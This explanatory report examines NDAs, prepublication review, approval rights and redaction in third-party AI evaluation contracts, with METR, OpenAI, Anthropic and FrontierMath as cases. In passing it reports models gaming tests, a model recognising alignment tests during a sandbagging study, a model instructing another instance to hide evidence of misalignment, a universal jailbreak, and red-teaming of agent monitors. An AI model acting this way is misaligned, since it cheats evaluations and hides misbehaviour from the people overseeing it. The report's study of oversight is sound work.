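# Publication rights, prepublication review and confidentiality in third-party AI evaluation agreements

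## External evaluators, their agreements with developers, and why secrecy enters

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of AI models, or the checking of safety claims about them, by a person or organisation outside the company that built them. This report calls the company the *developer* and the outside party the *external evaluator*. Much of the work is *pre-deployment evaluation*, which takes place before a model's public release, when nobody outside the company can use the model without the developer's permission. Developers give that permission under a contract that also sets what the evaluator may publish, who reads the text first and which facts stay secret.

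The best-known evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. SecureBio works on biological weapons risks, and Irregular works on cyberattacks. Governments also have their own testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which worked with OpenAI to find security holes in its ChatGPT Agent product.

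Most third-party evaluation depends on the developer's cooperation. Of the 15 model evaluation reports that METR lists between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 are labelled "partnership". The other three had no company involvement and cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone could download. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though it accepts free access and tokens (units of model use).

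*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides OpenAI's outside assessments by method. Some evaluators run their own tests on the model. Others review the developer's methods and evidence without repeating the experiments. Individual specialists, such as biologists, try the model on tasks from their field and fill in surveys about how much it helped. The difference matters for publication because an organisation that runs its own tests may want to write its own report, while a biologist who fills in a survey is supplying material for OpenAI's. OpenAI offers to pay for all of this work and states that payment does not depend on the results.

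Readers learn the findings from system cards, risk reports and reports that evaluators may publish under their own names. A *system card*, which a developer publishes with a model, describes the model's capabilities, risks and tests, and often includes a summary of what outsiders found. A *risk report* is a developer's periodic written case about the risks of its models and practices. It can have both a private and a public version. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR received a private version and other unpublished data from Anthropic, while the public got a redacted version. The evaluation agreement itself usually stays private, and outsiders know about such agreements from excerpts and descriptions that developers, evaluators and journalists have released.

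### Four contract terms that are easy to confuse

A *nondisclosure agreement* (NDA) is a contract that forbids the recipient from sharing specified confidential information. In *prepublication review*, the developer reads an evaluator's text before it is published. An *approval right* is a contractual right to block publication by withholding consent. *Redaction* is the removal of particular passages or figures from a text that is otherwise published.

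Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft that an unreleased model completed 14 of 20 simulated break-ins, then adds a second sentence explaining that it would have done better with a training method the developer plans to introduce in the spring. The NDA covers the training method, so the evaluator may not mention it to anyone, even privately. Under prepublication review alone, the developer reads the draft, points out that one of the 20 tasks was faulty and asks for milder wording, and the evaluator decides how to respond. With an approval right, the developer can block both sentences by refusing consent. With a right to redact its plans, the developer can strike the second sentence, but the public still learns the score. If free to do so, the evaluator can also add a *redaction statement*, a public note on what kind of material is missing and whether it mattered to the conclusions.

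One agreement can include several of these terms, and much of their effect depends on how the contract defines them. If it defines the score itself as confidential, a developer with the right to redact confidential information can remove both sentences, which makes that right much like a veto.

### From informal pilots to published terms

In early 2023 METR, then a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. In 2024 it published a correction because some people had come to think of this work as auditing. METR said it should not be considered to have "audited" either model and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under NDA. It had neither a right nor a responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies, and nobody formally expected the findings to inform a release decision. METR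 also had less access than it thought a proper evaluation required. According to OpenAI's GPT-4 system card, ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks) and never had the released version, which improved on some of the weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions.

METR lists a March 2023 report on GPT-4 and Claude. The agreement gave METR no right to release its findings, so the companies presumably gave permission for the ones it published. This is the baseline for comparing later arrangements.

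The terms have changed unevenly since then. In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts, including a clause that requires evaluators to get its written approval before publishing. A few months later, in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, participating companies received a draft one week before the planned publication date, explicitly for notice and not for approval. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Yet two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as recently as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (carried by The Indian Express as *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that this did not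 accurately characterise all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. On 15 October Anthropic announced terms under which it can redact METR's reports but cannot veto them, while evaluators at its entry level still need its approval.

### One evaluation, from signing to publication

A nonprofit preparing to test how well an unreleased model can break into computer networks typically signs a contract with the developer first. The contract settles what counts as confidential and whether the evaluator may publish at all. It can also settle whether the public learns that the evaluation took place. In its 2026 pilot, METR offered companies a *silent exit*, a right to leave without any public notice. Under such a term, readers cannot tell whether a company missing from the report declined at the start or withdrew after seeing something it disliked.

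The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model. OpenAI has given evaluators early checkpoints (snapshots of a model in development), selected results of its own tests, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. What evaluators can find depends on this access. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo Research tested GPT‑5.5 for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test. Apollo set up a situation in which the model understood that high scores might lead its developer to remove abilities or block its release. GPT‑5.5 still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples Apollo found moderate or stronger signs in the reasoning traces that the model recognised an alignment test, against 0% of the comparison samples. Without the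 traces, Apollo could have reported only the correct answers. Evaluators therefore also need permission to describe their access, and METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow transparency about its limits.

During testing, secrecy also applies within the evaluator's own organization. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Its researchers refer to an unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and only those working on that evaluation can see the model's output. This protects the developer but excludes colleagues who might have caught a mistake. METR also tells staff to base comments about developers only on public information, and warns them that even confirming a lack of access reveals information. METR's silence about an upcoming model therefore should not count as evidence about that model in either direction.

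Evaluators usually give their findings to the developer first, and the findings can do some good even if they are never published. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, outside reviewers examined its method for estimating how dangerous a malicious user could make the models. OpenAI changed the method in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the rest. But a developer could also ignore an unwelcome finding. What happens then depends on whether the contract lets the evaluator tell the public or a government. METR had no such right in 2023.

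The developer then reviews a draft of the report. A deadline is important because a review without one can delay the report until long after the model's release, too late for the findings to influence the release decision. The scope of the review also matters. OpenAI says it checks drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but a developer's comments can go further. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, investigated a 2026 incident in which agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the infrastructure of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Reuters, the two nonprofits said they edited their report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from redactions of nonpublic information, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. They also acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers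 from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and redacting.

When the developer releases the model, it publishes the system card with its own summary of the evaluation. For specialists who only filled in surveys, this summary may be the sole public record of their work. OpenAI, for example, reported the results of its biology panels in the system cards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT‑5. The contract also determines whether an evaluator may see the summary in advance or contradict it afterwards.

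The evaluator publishes its own report last, if the terms allow one. METR and Irregular published reports on GPT‑5, and Apollo Research published one on OpenAI's o1, after OpenAI had reviewed them. At this stage, a developer with a right to redact can remove a figure or a paragraph, and readers learn of the gap only if the evaluator is allowed to issue a redaction statement.

### What developers protect, and what readers need

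Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons why the company cannot publish everything that bears on safety: some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as information about computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Actual arrangements protect other kinds of material too.

Trade secrets are the concern raised most often. According to Reuters' sources, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that *embedded evaluators*, who work inside the company with access close to an employee's, could carry proprietary information to rivals. The parties have discussed having company staff observe these teams at work, and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Unreleased products are also sensitive, because competitors could learn what is coming from a leaked capability or test date. Other material, such as customer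 data and legally privileged information, would be confidential in almost any business. Even the six METR employees who now have company hardware and office space at Anthropic cannot see it, as CNA reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They also cannot see the model architecture, which is the design of the system itself.

The public may be safer when hazardous details are left out of a published evaluation. Expert testers at the UK's AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT‑5.5, a single attack pattern that got prohibited answers to all the malicious cyber queries OpenAI had supplied. Readers benefit from knowing that the attack existed and how strong it was, but few need instructions for carrying it out. Developers sometimes extend this reasoning to commercial secrets. In November 2026, Anthropic redacted a good deal of a METR assessment.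 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that the material was commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. The second argument is hard for outsiders to assess because the evidence for it is the redacted material.

Evaluators want to control their conclusions. In a public letter, more than 200 researchers asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Readers need accurate conclusions, including ones the developer would rather not see published. For example, in its November 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in question was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

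Readers also need to know the limits of a result, because they can change its meaning. METR's first count put GPT‑5.4's time horizon, the length of task it could be expected to complete, at roughly 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests. In its playbook, OpenAI asks evaluators to report what they tested, with what budget, and how they checked for such distortions, but it makes those details "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

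The harm done by that exception depends on what is redacted. Training methods and internal test scores often bear on whether a model is dangerous, while customer names and legal memos seldom do. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that this overlap between confidential and safety-relevant information leads to arguments and redactions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary, which leaves open who decides what is necessary. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the public cannot yet simply rely on evaluators' judgement, because researchers have not yet agreed on how to test whether more capable AI would work against the people meant to control it, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. If she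 is right, a verdict without its supporting evidence is less informative here than in a field with agreed tests, and redacting technical evidence does more harm.

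## What nondisclosure agreements cover and how long they bind

The most detailed public evidence about evaluators' NDAs is the appendix to OpenAI's November 2025 post on external testing. It contains three excerpts from the company's contracts for pre-deployment evaluation. OpenAI calls them "illustrative", so it is unclear how many evaluators signed this wording and what the surrounding clauses contain.

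The excerpts seem to come from more than one template. In two of them, the evaluator is a "Supplier" who performs "Services" and creates "Work Product". The other excerpt refers to a "Researcher" and a "Receiving Party", and uses "Proprietary Information" instead of "Confidential Information". Only this excerpt has a time limit, an exception for independent work and a procedure for court orders. An evaluator's freedom could therefore depend on which template it signed, and the appendix does not match templates to organisations.

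### What counts as confidential

The supplier wording covers any information about OpenAI's business, products, customers, technology or research that the evaluator gains through the work, even if OpenAI has not labeled it confidential. If an engineer mentions a launch date during a call about login details, the evaluator has to keep that date secret.

Unlike an ordinary NDA, which protects what one side tells the other, this one also covers the evaluator's own work product, presumably its scores, transcripts and drafts, though the excerpt does not define the term. The evaluator may not disclose any of this to others or use it except in its work for OpenAI. Taken literally, this would stop a tester who learns from an unreleased OpenAI model that one of its tasks has a loophole from using that knowledge to fix the task before testing a Google model.

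The supplier excerpt on publication is less strict. It lets the evaluator use its work product in noncommercial research if the text reveals no confidential information and OpenAI approves it first. It also describes confidential information more narrowly, listing OpenAI's non-public models, their outputs, and any work product that the evaluator created or discovered by using them. If all work product were confidential, as in the broader description, the evaluator could publish almost nothing without special permission. The narrower description is more consistent with a clause meant to allow publication, but it begins with "includes without limitation", so OpenAI could still argue for the broader one.

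The terms of the agreement are also confidential, so an evaluator under this clause cannot show readers the conditions under which it wrote its report. OpenAI's appendix helps a little by making the quoted wording public, but an evaluator that confirmed which of those clauses its own contract contains would arguably still reveal a confidential term.

### Exceptions and court orders

Both wordings exclude information that is already public or that the evaluator rightfully had beforehand or received from someone else. The evaluator carries much of the burden of proof. A biologist who wrote a test question years before seeing a similar one at OpenAI would need a dated file to show it.

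The researcher wording also excludes information that the evaluator's staff developed independently, if those people had no access to OpenAI's secrets. This gives an evaluator a contractual reason to keep its teams apart. If one team sees an unreleased model cheat on a coding test in an unusual way, and colleagues who know nothing about that test later find the same trick in a publicly available model, the colleagues may publish as long as they can document that they never saw the private result. The supplier wording has no such exception, so an evaluator bound by it would have to argue that the discovery never came from its work for OpenAI.

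Courts and legislatures can also demand information. The researcher wording lets an evaluator make disclosures that a law or court order requires, but the evaluator must try to limit them, seek confidential treatment or a protective order (a court's restriction on who may see the material), and let OpenAI take part in the proceeding. An evaluator that received a subpoena could therefore hand over its transcripts, and OpenAI could argue for keeping them out of the public record. The clause does not cover a worried researcher who writes to a regulator unprompted, although whistleblower law may protect some such reports. The supplier excerpts do not mention compelled disclosure. An evaluator on those terms would probably still have to comply with a court order, since a private contract cannot ordinarily override one, but it would have no agreed procedure to follow.

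### How long the duty lasts

Under the researcher wording, the duty to keep each piece of information secret ends two years after it is disclosed. If OpenAI shared a test result on 3 August 2026 and a description of a safeguard on 21 August 2026, the evaluator could discuss the result from 3 August 2028 and the safeguard from 21 August 2028.

Trade secrets are exempt from the two-year limit and stay confidential for as long as they remain trade secrets. A trade secret is, roughly, information that has commercial value because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Training methods would often qualify, but test scores are harder to classify. A model's failure on a biology exam may be worth little to a rival, while a score showing that an unreleased model is far ahead could be worth a lot, at least until the release. The excerpt has no procedure for settling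 such questions, so a cautious evaluator would still ask OpenAI for permission after the two years had passed.

A result kept confidential for two years, until August 2028, can help researchers check whether a developer's 2026 claims were accurate, but it comes too late for anyone deciding whether to use the model or how to regulate it.

The supplier excerpts give no end date for the duty to hold the information "in strict confidence." Another part of the contract may set one. If none does, the duty is open-ended.

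### How a release changes what is covered

Under the supplier wording, a model is non-public if OpenAI has not released it to the general public by the evaluator's proposed publication date, regardless of when the test took place. A transcript from an August test can therefore count as the output of a non-public model if the evaluator proposes to publish it in September, but not if the proposed date is in October and OpenAI has released the model by then.

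This makes the evaluator's freedom to publish depend on the developer's release schedule. If OpenAI postpones a release from September to November, a paper planned for October would be about a non-public model. If it cancels the release, the model stays non-public indefinitely. OpenAI could cancel because of what the evaluators found, and the public would then have no right to read those findings.

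The definition also includes "versions and snapshots", so releasing a finished model does not make its earlier checkpoints public. A snapshot that OpenAI never releases stays non-public indefinitely. The researcher wording has much the same effect because it exempts only the version that OpenAI has made generally available.

Evaluators often work with versions of a model that the public never gets. In a 2025 survey of developers' safety practices by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, the deepest access OpenAI reported for evaluators of its o3 model was to a base model or a "helpful-only" version, which answers even harmful requests. These versions show most clearly what a model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. Under both wordings, the evaluator needs OpenAI's permission to publish what it learned from them. OpenAI sometimes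 gives permission, as the published reports on GPT‑5 and o1 show.

Neither wording defines a release, so it is unclear when a model stops being non-public during a staged launch. It presumably remains non-public while only selected companies can use it and becomes public once any paying subscriber can.

### A worked example: testing in August, a paper in October

Suppose a nonprofit tests two versions of an OpenAI model from 3 to 21 August 2026. One is the launch candidate, which OpenAI releases unchanged on 15 September. The other is an earlier checkpoint, which OpenAI never releases. The nonprofit wants to publish a paper on 20 October that contains five items. In the table, "confidential" means the nonprofit needs OpenAI's written permission to include the item.

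| Item | Supplier wording | Researcher wording |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the released model | Unclear: the model is public by October, but the score is still work product | Probably free |
| Score on the unreleased checkpoint | Confidential, with no end date in the excerpts | Confidential until about August 2028, or longer if it is a trade secret |
| Excerpt from the model's reasoning | Confidential if it comes from the checkpoint; unclear if it comes from the released model | The same |
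| The fee | Confidential, as a term of the agreement | Unclear: the excerpt does not define proprietary information |
| Risk conclusion that rests on OpenAI's private data | Probably confidential | Unclear |

Even a "free" item does not free the whole paper under the supplier wording, because OpenAI must still approve the text.

Under the researcher wording, the score on the released model is the easiest item to publish, but OpenAI's answer to the Future of Life Institute suggests otherwise. The company wrote that evaluators may publish without approval if they test the deployed model independently, but that results from the pre-release period are under NDA and need prior approval. On that account, the August score is still restricted in October, although the public has been using the same model for five weeks. The nonprofit could avoid the problem by repeating the test on the public product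 after 15 September and reporting the new number. It would also have to be sure that the two versions were identical, and evaluators do not always know this, as with ARC, which never had the released version of GPT‑4.

The nonprofit cannot repeat the test on the checkpoint because it no longer has access. The date in the table is also uncertain. The two years run from the "disclosure" of the information, but the nonprofit produced this score itself, so nobody disclosed it to the nonprofit.

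The reasoning excerpt is a difficult case because a model can be public while its raw chain of thought stays hidden from ordinary users. The nonprofit saw the reasoning only because OpenAI gave it special access, so under the supplier wording OpenAI could classify the excerpt as information that the nonprofit obtained through its services. METR (2026) takes the cautious view in its own data rules and puts any output that includes hidden chain of thought in the same category as output from private models.

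The paper can cite OpenAI's public statement that it offers compensation to all its assessors. But if the contract's terms are secret, the paper may not be able to disclose the amount or the fact that this nonprofit accepted payment.

The risk conclusion may be what readers want most. Suppose the nonprofit writes that the model probably could not run a cyberattack without human help, and bases this partly on internal test results that OpenAI showed it. The sentence contains none of OpenAI's figures, but it is still work product, and the nonprofit used confidential information to reach it. OpenAI could reasonably object if the conclusion were specific enough for a rival to work out the figures behind it. Its case against a general verdict would be much weaker, but the excerpts do not separate a conclusion from its supporting evidence.

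### What other developers have made public

No NDA text for evaluators at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI has been found, though such agreements may exist. xAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no outside tests for dangerous capabilities before releasing the model in question. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, said that outside testing had taken place but preferred not to name the testers. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, but its report, as carried by The Indian Express, does not name the company or give the contract's definition of "confidential".

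Anthropic has described its publication terms for evaluators but, as far as is known, has not released the contracts. CNA's account of the October 2026 announcement lists what stays off limits to METR but gives no end date for the confidentiality duty. Anthropic's *Independent Contractor Agreement* (2026), a general form for consultants, is the closest public text. Nothing in it suggests that evaluators sign it, but it shows how differently a developer can draft the same clauses.

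In that form, confidential information is only what Anthropic discloses to the consultant and either marks as confidential or could reasonably expect the consultant to recognise as confidential. The consultant's own findings are not automatically included, but a separate clause gives Anthropic ownership of discoveries and written works that come out of the job, so the consultant could hardly publish them freely. Independently developed information is an exception to confidentiality. The consultant must notify Anthropic before obeying a court order to disclose confidential information, unless the law forbids it.

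The duty of confidentiality expires five years after the contract takes effect, with no extra time for trade secrets. For a contract that began in August 2026, it would end in August 2031. Under OpenAI's researcher wording, the duty would end three years earlier for an ordinary fact learned in August 2026, but could last beyond August 2031 for a trade secret.

The form also bars consultants from similar work for any other frontier developer during the contract and for up to six months afterwards. METR works with several developers at once and could not accept that term, so evaluators like METR presumably have different contracts.

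### How evaluators keep secrets from their own staff

OpenAI's supplier wording requires evaluators to set up procedures that minimise the chance of a leak. METR's February 2026 statement on confidentiality describes such procedures in detail but does not link them to any particular contract.

For each evaluation of a non-public model, METR makes a secret copy of its agent and analysis code that only the people on that project can open. New employees practise answering sensitive questions in live mock interviews. In its policy, METR warns them about small ways information can leak, such as through a calendar event title on a meeting-room display, poor soundproofing, or a bet on a public prediction market about something they know from work. METR encourages staff to report possible slips in a dedicated channel, and it logs and reviews slips and near misses.

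METR requires staff to base their comments about developers on public information only. They may still say that METR found one developer's model better than another's at general autonomous tasks, but outside official communication they should not say that no developer has anything close to a certain ability. A researcher who knows from private tests that a public claim is false therefore cannot easily correct it.

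Secrecy can keep findings even from most of an evaluator's own staff. In March 2026, METR described an exercise that looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents (METR, 2026). The exercise found several new vulnerabilities, none of which, in METR's view, severely undermined the main claims of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic received a 26-page report, and some of METR's staff received a redacted version. The public has METR's overall judgement, but few people at METR or elsewhere outside Anthropic could check the argument for it.

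Two security incidents at METR show why such barriers are useful. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using AI models from a researcher's personal cloud server in March. They used about $600,000 in credits over three weeks. The researcher had no access to sensitive material, so the key gave access only to public models. In May, METR accidentally made its unpublished evaluation data accessible through a public website. The database also contained some output from sensitive models that should not have been there. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. Attackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or reached private data. Several AI companies read METR's account before publication, and METR made minor wording changes after their comments.

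### FrontierMath and the undisclosed funder

A contract can let an evaluator publish its results but bar it from disclosing facts that readers need to interpret them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, had such a contract for FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems for testing AI models. FrontierMath was a commissioned benchmark, not a pre-deployment evaluation, but the contract's confidentiality requirement resembles the clause in OpenAI's supplier wording that makes the terms of the contract confidential.

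Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and owned them, but the public first learned of its involvement on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced o3. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with 2% for the best earlier model. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The LessWrong post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* pointed out that the paper's four earlier versions had no such line.

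The contract explains part of the delay. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, the institute needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement and received it before the o3 announcement. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch put it more strongly in a comment under the LessWrong post, writing that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing its funding source and OpenAI's access to the data. The two accounts are compatible if the contract banned disclosure unless OpenAI agreed to it. Besiroglu's wording suggests a clause about these particular facts, while Epoch's would also fit a general confidentiality rule.

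Epoch AI said the agreement allowed it to tell the contributing mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Besiroglu said that Epoch told some of them, but not systematically, and did not name the company. More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the problems, under NDAs that covered only the problems. Even after getting permission, Epoch at first announced the partnership without explaining that OpenAI owned the problems and had access to most of the solutions. By 21 January 2025, Fortune had covered the dispute in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal* (Meyer, 2025).

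OpenAI had the questions and answers and ran the o3 test itself, which affects how much weight the 25% score deserves. Someone who believed that only Epoch held the problems would have taken the score as a result on questions OpenAI had never seen. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement not to train models on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought the score was legitimate but said Epoch had not yet verified it independently. Epoch was still preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would not receive.

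Epoch AI had always been free to test any model on FrontierMath and publish the score, but it lacked permission to say who had paid for the benchmark and who had seen the answers. It later acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in the FrontierMath results of OpenAI's models, and it committed to keeping ownership of the benchmarks it develops in future.

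## Reports that the developer must approve before publication

Evaluators that test OpenAI's unreleased models have needed its permission to publish a report. The supplier wording requires them to submit any research text to OpenAI "for review and approval in writing prior to any publication or disclosure". Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose who had funded its benchmark.

### From draft to approval

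The evaluator first sends OpenAI a draft, often under time pressure. METR received an early checkpoint of GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on 4 November 2025. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have distorted results from the final checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its tests. It sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later and published the report later that month.

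METR says OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Lawyers can judge whether a passage breaches the contract. Communications staff may only have coordinated the timing with OpenAI's own announcement, but their job usually includes protecting a company's image, which is different from keeping secrets or correcting mistakes.

The clause lists no grounds on which OpenAI may ask for changes or refuse consent. It also sets no deadline, does not require OpenAI to give reasons, and includes no appeal process, though other parts of the contract might cover these points. Suppose a biosecurity group submits a draft on 2 March, and OpenAI releases the model on 16 March without having replied. Under the published wording, the group has to keep waiting. If OpenAI refuses, the group can revise and resubmit the report, or repeat whatever tests it can on the public model.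 It may not be free to announce the refusal, because the clause covers "any" disclosure, which could include a conference talk or a briefing for legislators.

### A clause wider than its stated purpose

OpenAI says it reviews and approves publications to ensure confidentiality and factual accuracy. But the ban on revealing confidential information is a separate condition, so a report that contains none still needs approval.

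OpenAI could answer that it has to read a draft to know whether it contains secrets, and that it enforces the ban on disclosing them by requiring approval. That justifies reading every draft. But a narrower clause would let OpenAI withhold consent only for passages that reveal confidential information or misstate a fact, and the published clause doesn't include that limit.

Accuracy is also a flexible standard. How many tasks a model failed is a factual question, but whether its safeguards are adequate is partly a matter of judgement, and a developer that disagrees with the evaluator's answer may sincerely consider it inaccurate. An approval right allows the developer to withhold consent until the evaluator changes its answer, whereas a right to comment would only allow it to try to persuade the evaluator.

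The researcher wording gives OpenAI less power, since results from the generally available version of a model need no approval.

### METR's independence notes

METR attached a "note on independence" to its reports on GPT‑5 (August 2025), GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT‑5.6 Sol (June 2026). These notes are the best public evidence of how OpenAI has used its approval right.

METR states in the November and June notes that it worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI required approval before publication because it had shared sensitive information. METR had an "informal understanding" with OpenAI that OpenAI would check for confidentiality and intellectual property issues, and that its approval would not cover conclusions about safety or risk. METR reports that the review did not lead it to change its conclusions, takeaways or tone, or to make any other change it considered problematic.

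METR also acknowledges that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so it tells readers not to treat the evaluations as "robust formal oversight". Lucas Sato, who works at METR, wrote in a comment on the forum LessWrong that the redactions to the GPT‑5 note had no effect on METR's conclusions or tone, and that this kind of review was reasonable for a public report that METR did not intend as formal oversight.

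Little changed between November and June, and OpenAI kept the same legal power to block conclusions. METR called the earlier arrangement a "pilot" and the later one an "evaluation". In November it said it could freely publish the parts that depended only on "access that is now public", and in June it replaced "access" with "information". The new word could be narrower, since OpenAI can release a model while keeping its raw reasoning secret, but the change may only be an edit for clarity.

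METR's account of the informal understanding mentions only confidentiality and intellectual property, while OpenAI says it checks for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality. The understanding is also weak protection in a dispute, because OpenAI could replace the staff who agreed to it and a court might give it little weight against a written approval right.

Readers can work out roughly which conclusions OpenAI could have blocked. METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max, and could probably have published that number without OpenAI's consent because the public could soon use the model. But METR's conclusion that further development posed low risk also depended on a forecast of OpenAI's progress over the next six months. One calculation gave a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and METR settled on a more conservative limit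 of 20 hours.

That calculation allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using similarly capable models internally for 60 days before the release. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything on the subject. It later received confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit, but the public doesn't know what that information was. If the information had pointed to a higher risk, OpenAI could have blocked the publication of any conclusion that depended on it.

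Private information mattered even more for GPT‑5.6 Sol because the model often cheated on METR's tests. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of its estimates robust, so it relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks.

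OpenAI approved some unflattering material. METR reported that its detected cheating rate for GPT‑5.6 Sol was higher than for any public model it had tested with the same setup. It also mentioned that OpenAI had told it about incidents in which the model tried to instruct another instance to conceal evidence of misalignment. But METR's overall verdict was reassuring, and none of the three reports shows how OpenAI would respond to a draft that called a model too dangerous to release.

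### What METR removed from the GPT‑5 report

Sato listed three redactions from the GPT‑5 report. METR removed details and specific language about its "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that it had shared with OpenAI on 1 August 2025.

The checklist is a set of questions METR asks a developer about matters METR cannot observe from outside. In the GPT‑5.1-Codex-Max report, METR published a summary of OpenAI's answers. OpenAI stated, for example, that no direct training pressure had encouraged the model to hide misaligned reasoning. METR had not verified the answers independently and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

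The exact wording of such answers matters. "No direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure, and a reader who sees only a paraphrase might miss the qualification. Removing the original language from the GPT‑5 report therefore made it harder to judge how much OpenAI had promised, even if METR's conclusion stayed the same. Without the reasoning extracts, readers also had less material for checking METR's interpretation of the model's behaviour.

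Sato's list is unusually informative because it shows what kind of material is missing and that METR did not count a risk conclusion among the redactions. Readers still have to take METR's word that the missing details would not have changed their overall understanding.

### Notice, comment, redaction and veto

Developers and evaluators use the word "review" for powers of very different strength. Suppose a nonprofit's draft contains a trade secret, a new method for shortening a model's reasoning to save computing power. The draft also concludes that the developer's monitoring would probably miss a model that sabotaged safety research.

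| Developer's power | Effect on the trade secret | Effect on the adverse conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The developer sees it before publication but cannot delete it; the NDA may still forbid the evaluator to publish it | It stays, and the developer can prepare a public reply |
| Comment | The developer asks the evaluator to remove it; the evaluator decides, within the limits of the NDA | The developer can argue for milder wording; the evaluator decides |
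| Redaction | The developer removes it | It stays if the developer may redact only secrets, though it may lose its supporting evidence |
| Veto | The developer refuses consent until the evaluator removes it | The developer can refuse consent until the evaluator softens or removes it |

METR's 2026 risk report pilot notified companies of the full draft. METR and Redwood's investigation of the Hugging Face incident involved comments and redactions. OpenAI's supplier clause lets the company veto publication.

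The powers are easy to separate when the secret is unrelated to the conclusion, but harder if the new method is the reason the monitoring would fail, perhaps because the shortened reasoning no longer contains the signs the monitor detects. A developer with a right to redact secrets could then remove the explanation and leave only the warning, so readers could not check why the nonprofit was worried. A developer with a veto could also block the warning.

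A veto also lets the developer bargain over wording. It can offer to approve the report next week if the evaluator changes "would probably miss" to "might miss". The evaluator may accept because a milder report before the release seems more useful than a stronger one that never appears. Readers could not tell from the published text that the evaluator changed the wording to get approval.

### Deeper access and the effect of an unused veto

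METR itself makes a case for developer review. It values developers' ability to share technical details with outsiders in confidence, and it calls a check for accidental leaks "very reasonable". An evaluator may not recognise every secret in its own draft, and the developer is better placed to notice them. For instance, a figure for how much text a model produced per task may look harmless but might help a rival estimate what the model costs to run.

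A developer may also grant access that it would otherwise refuse if it can control what is published. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise from 21 July to 11 August. One employee each from METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's system for detecting misbehaviour by its internal AI agents. They could read OpenAI's codebase, the monitor's configuration and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its technical staff.

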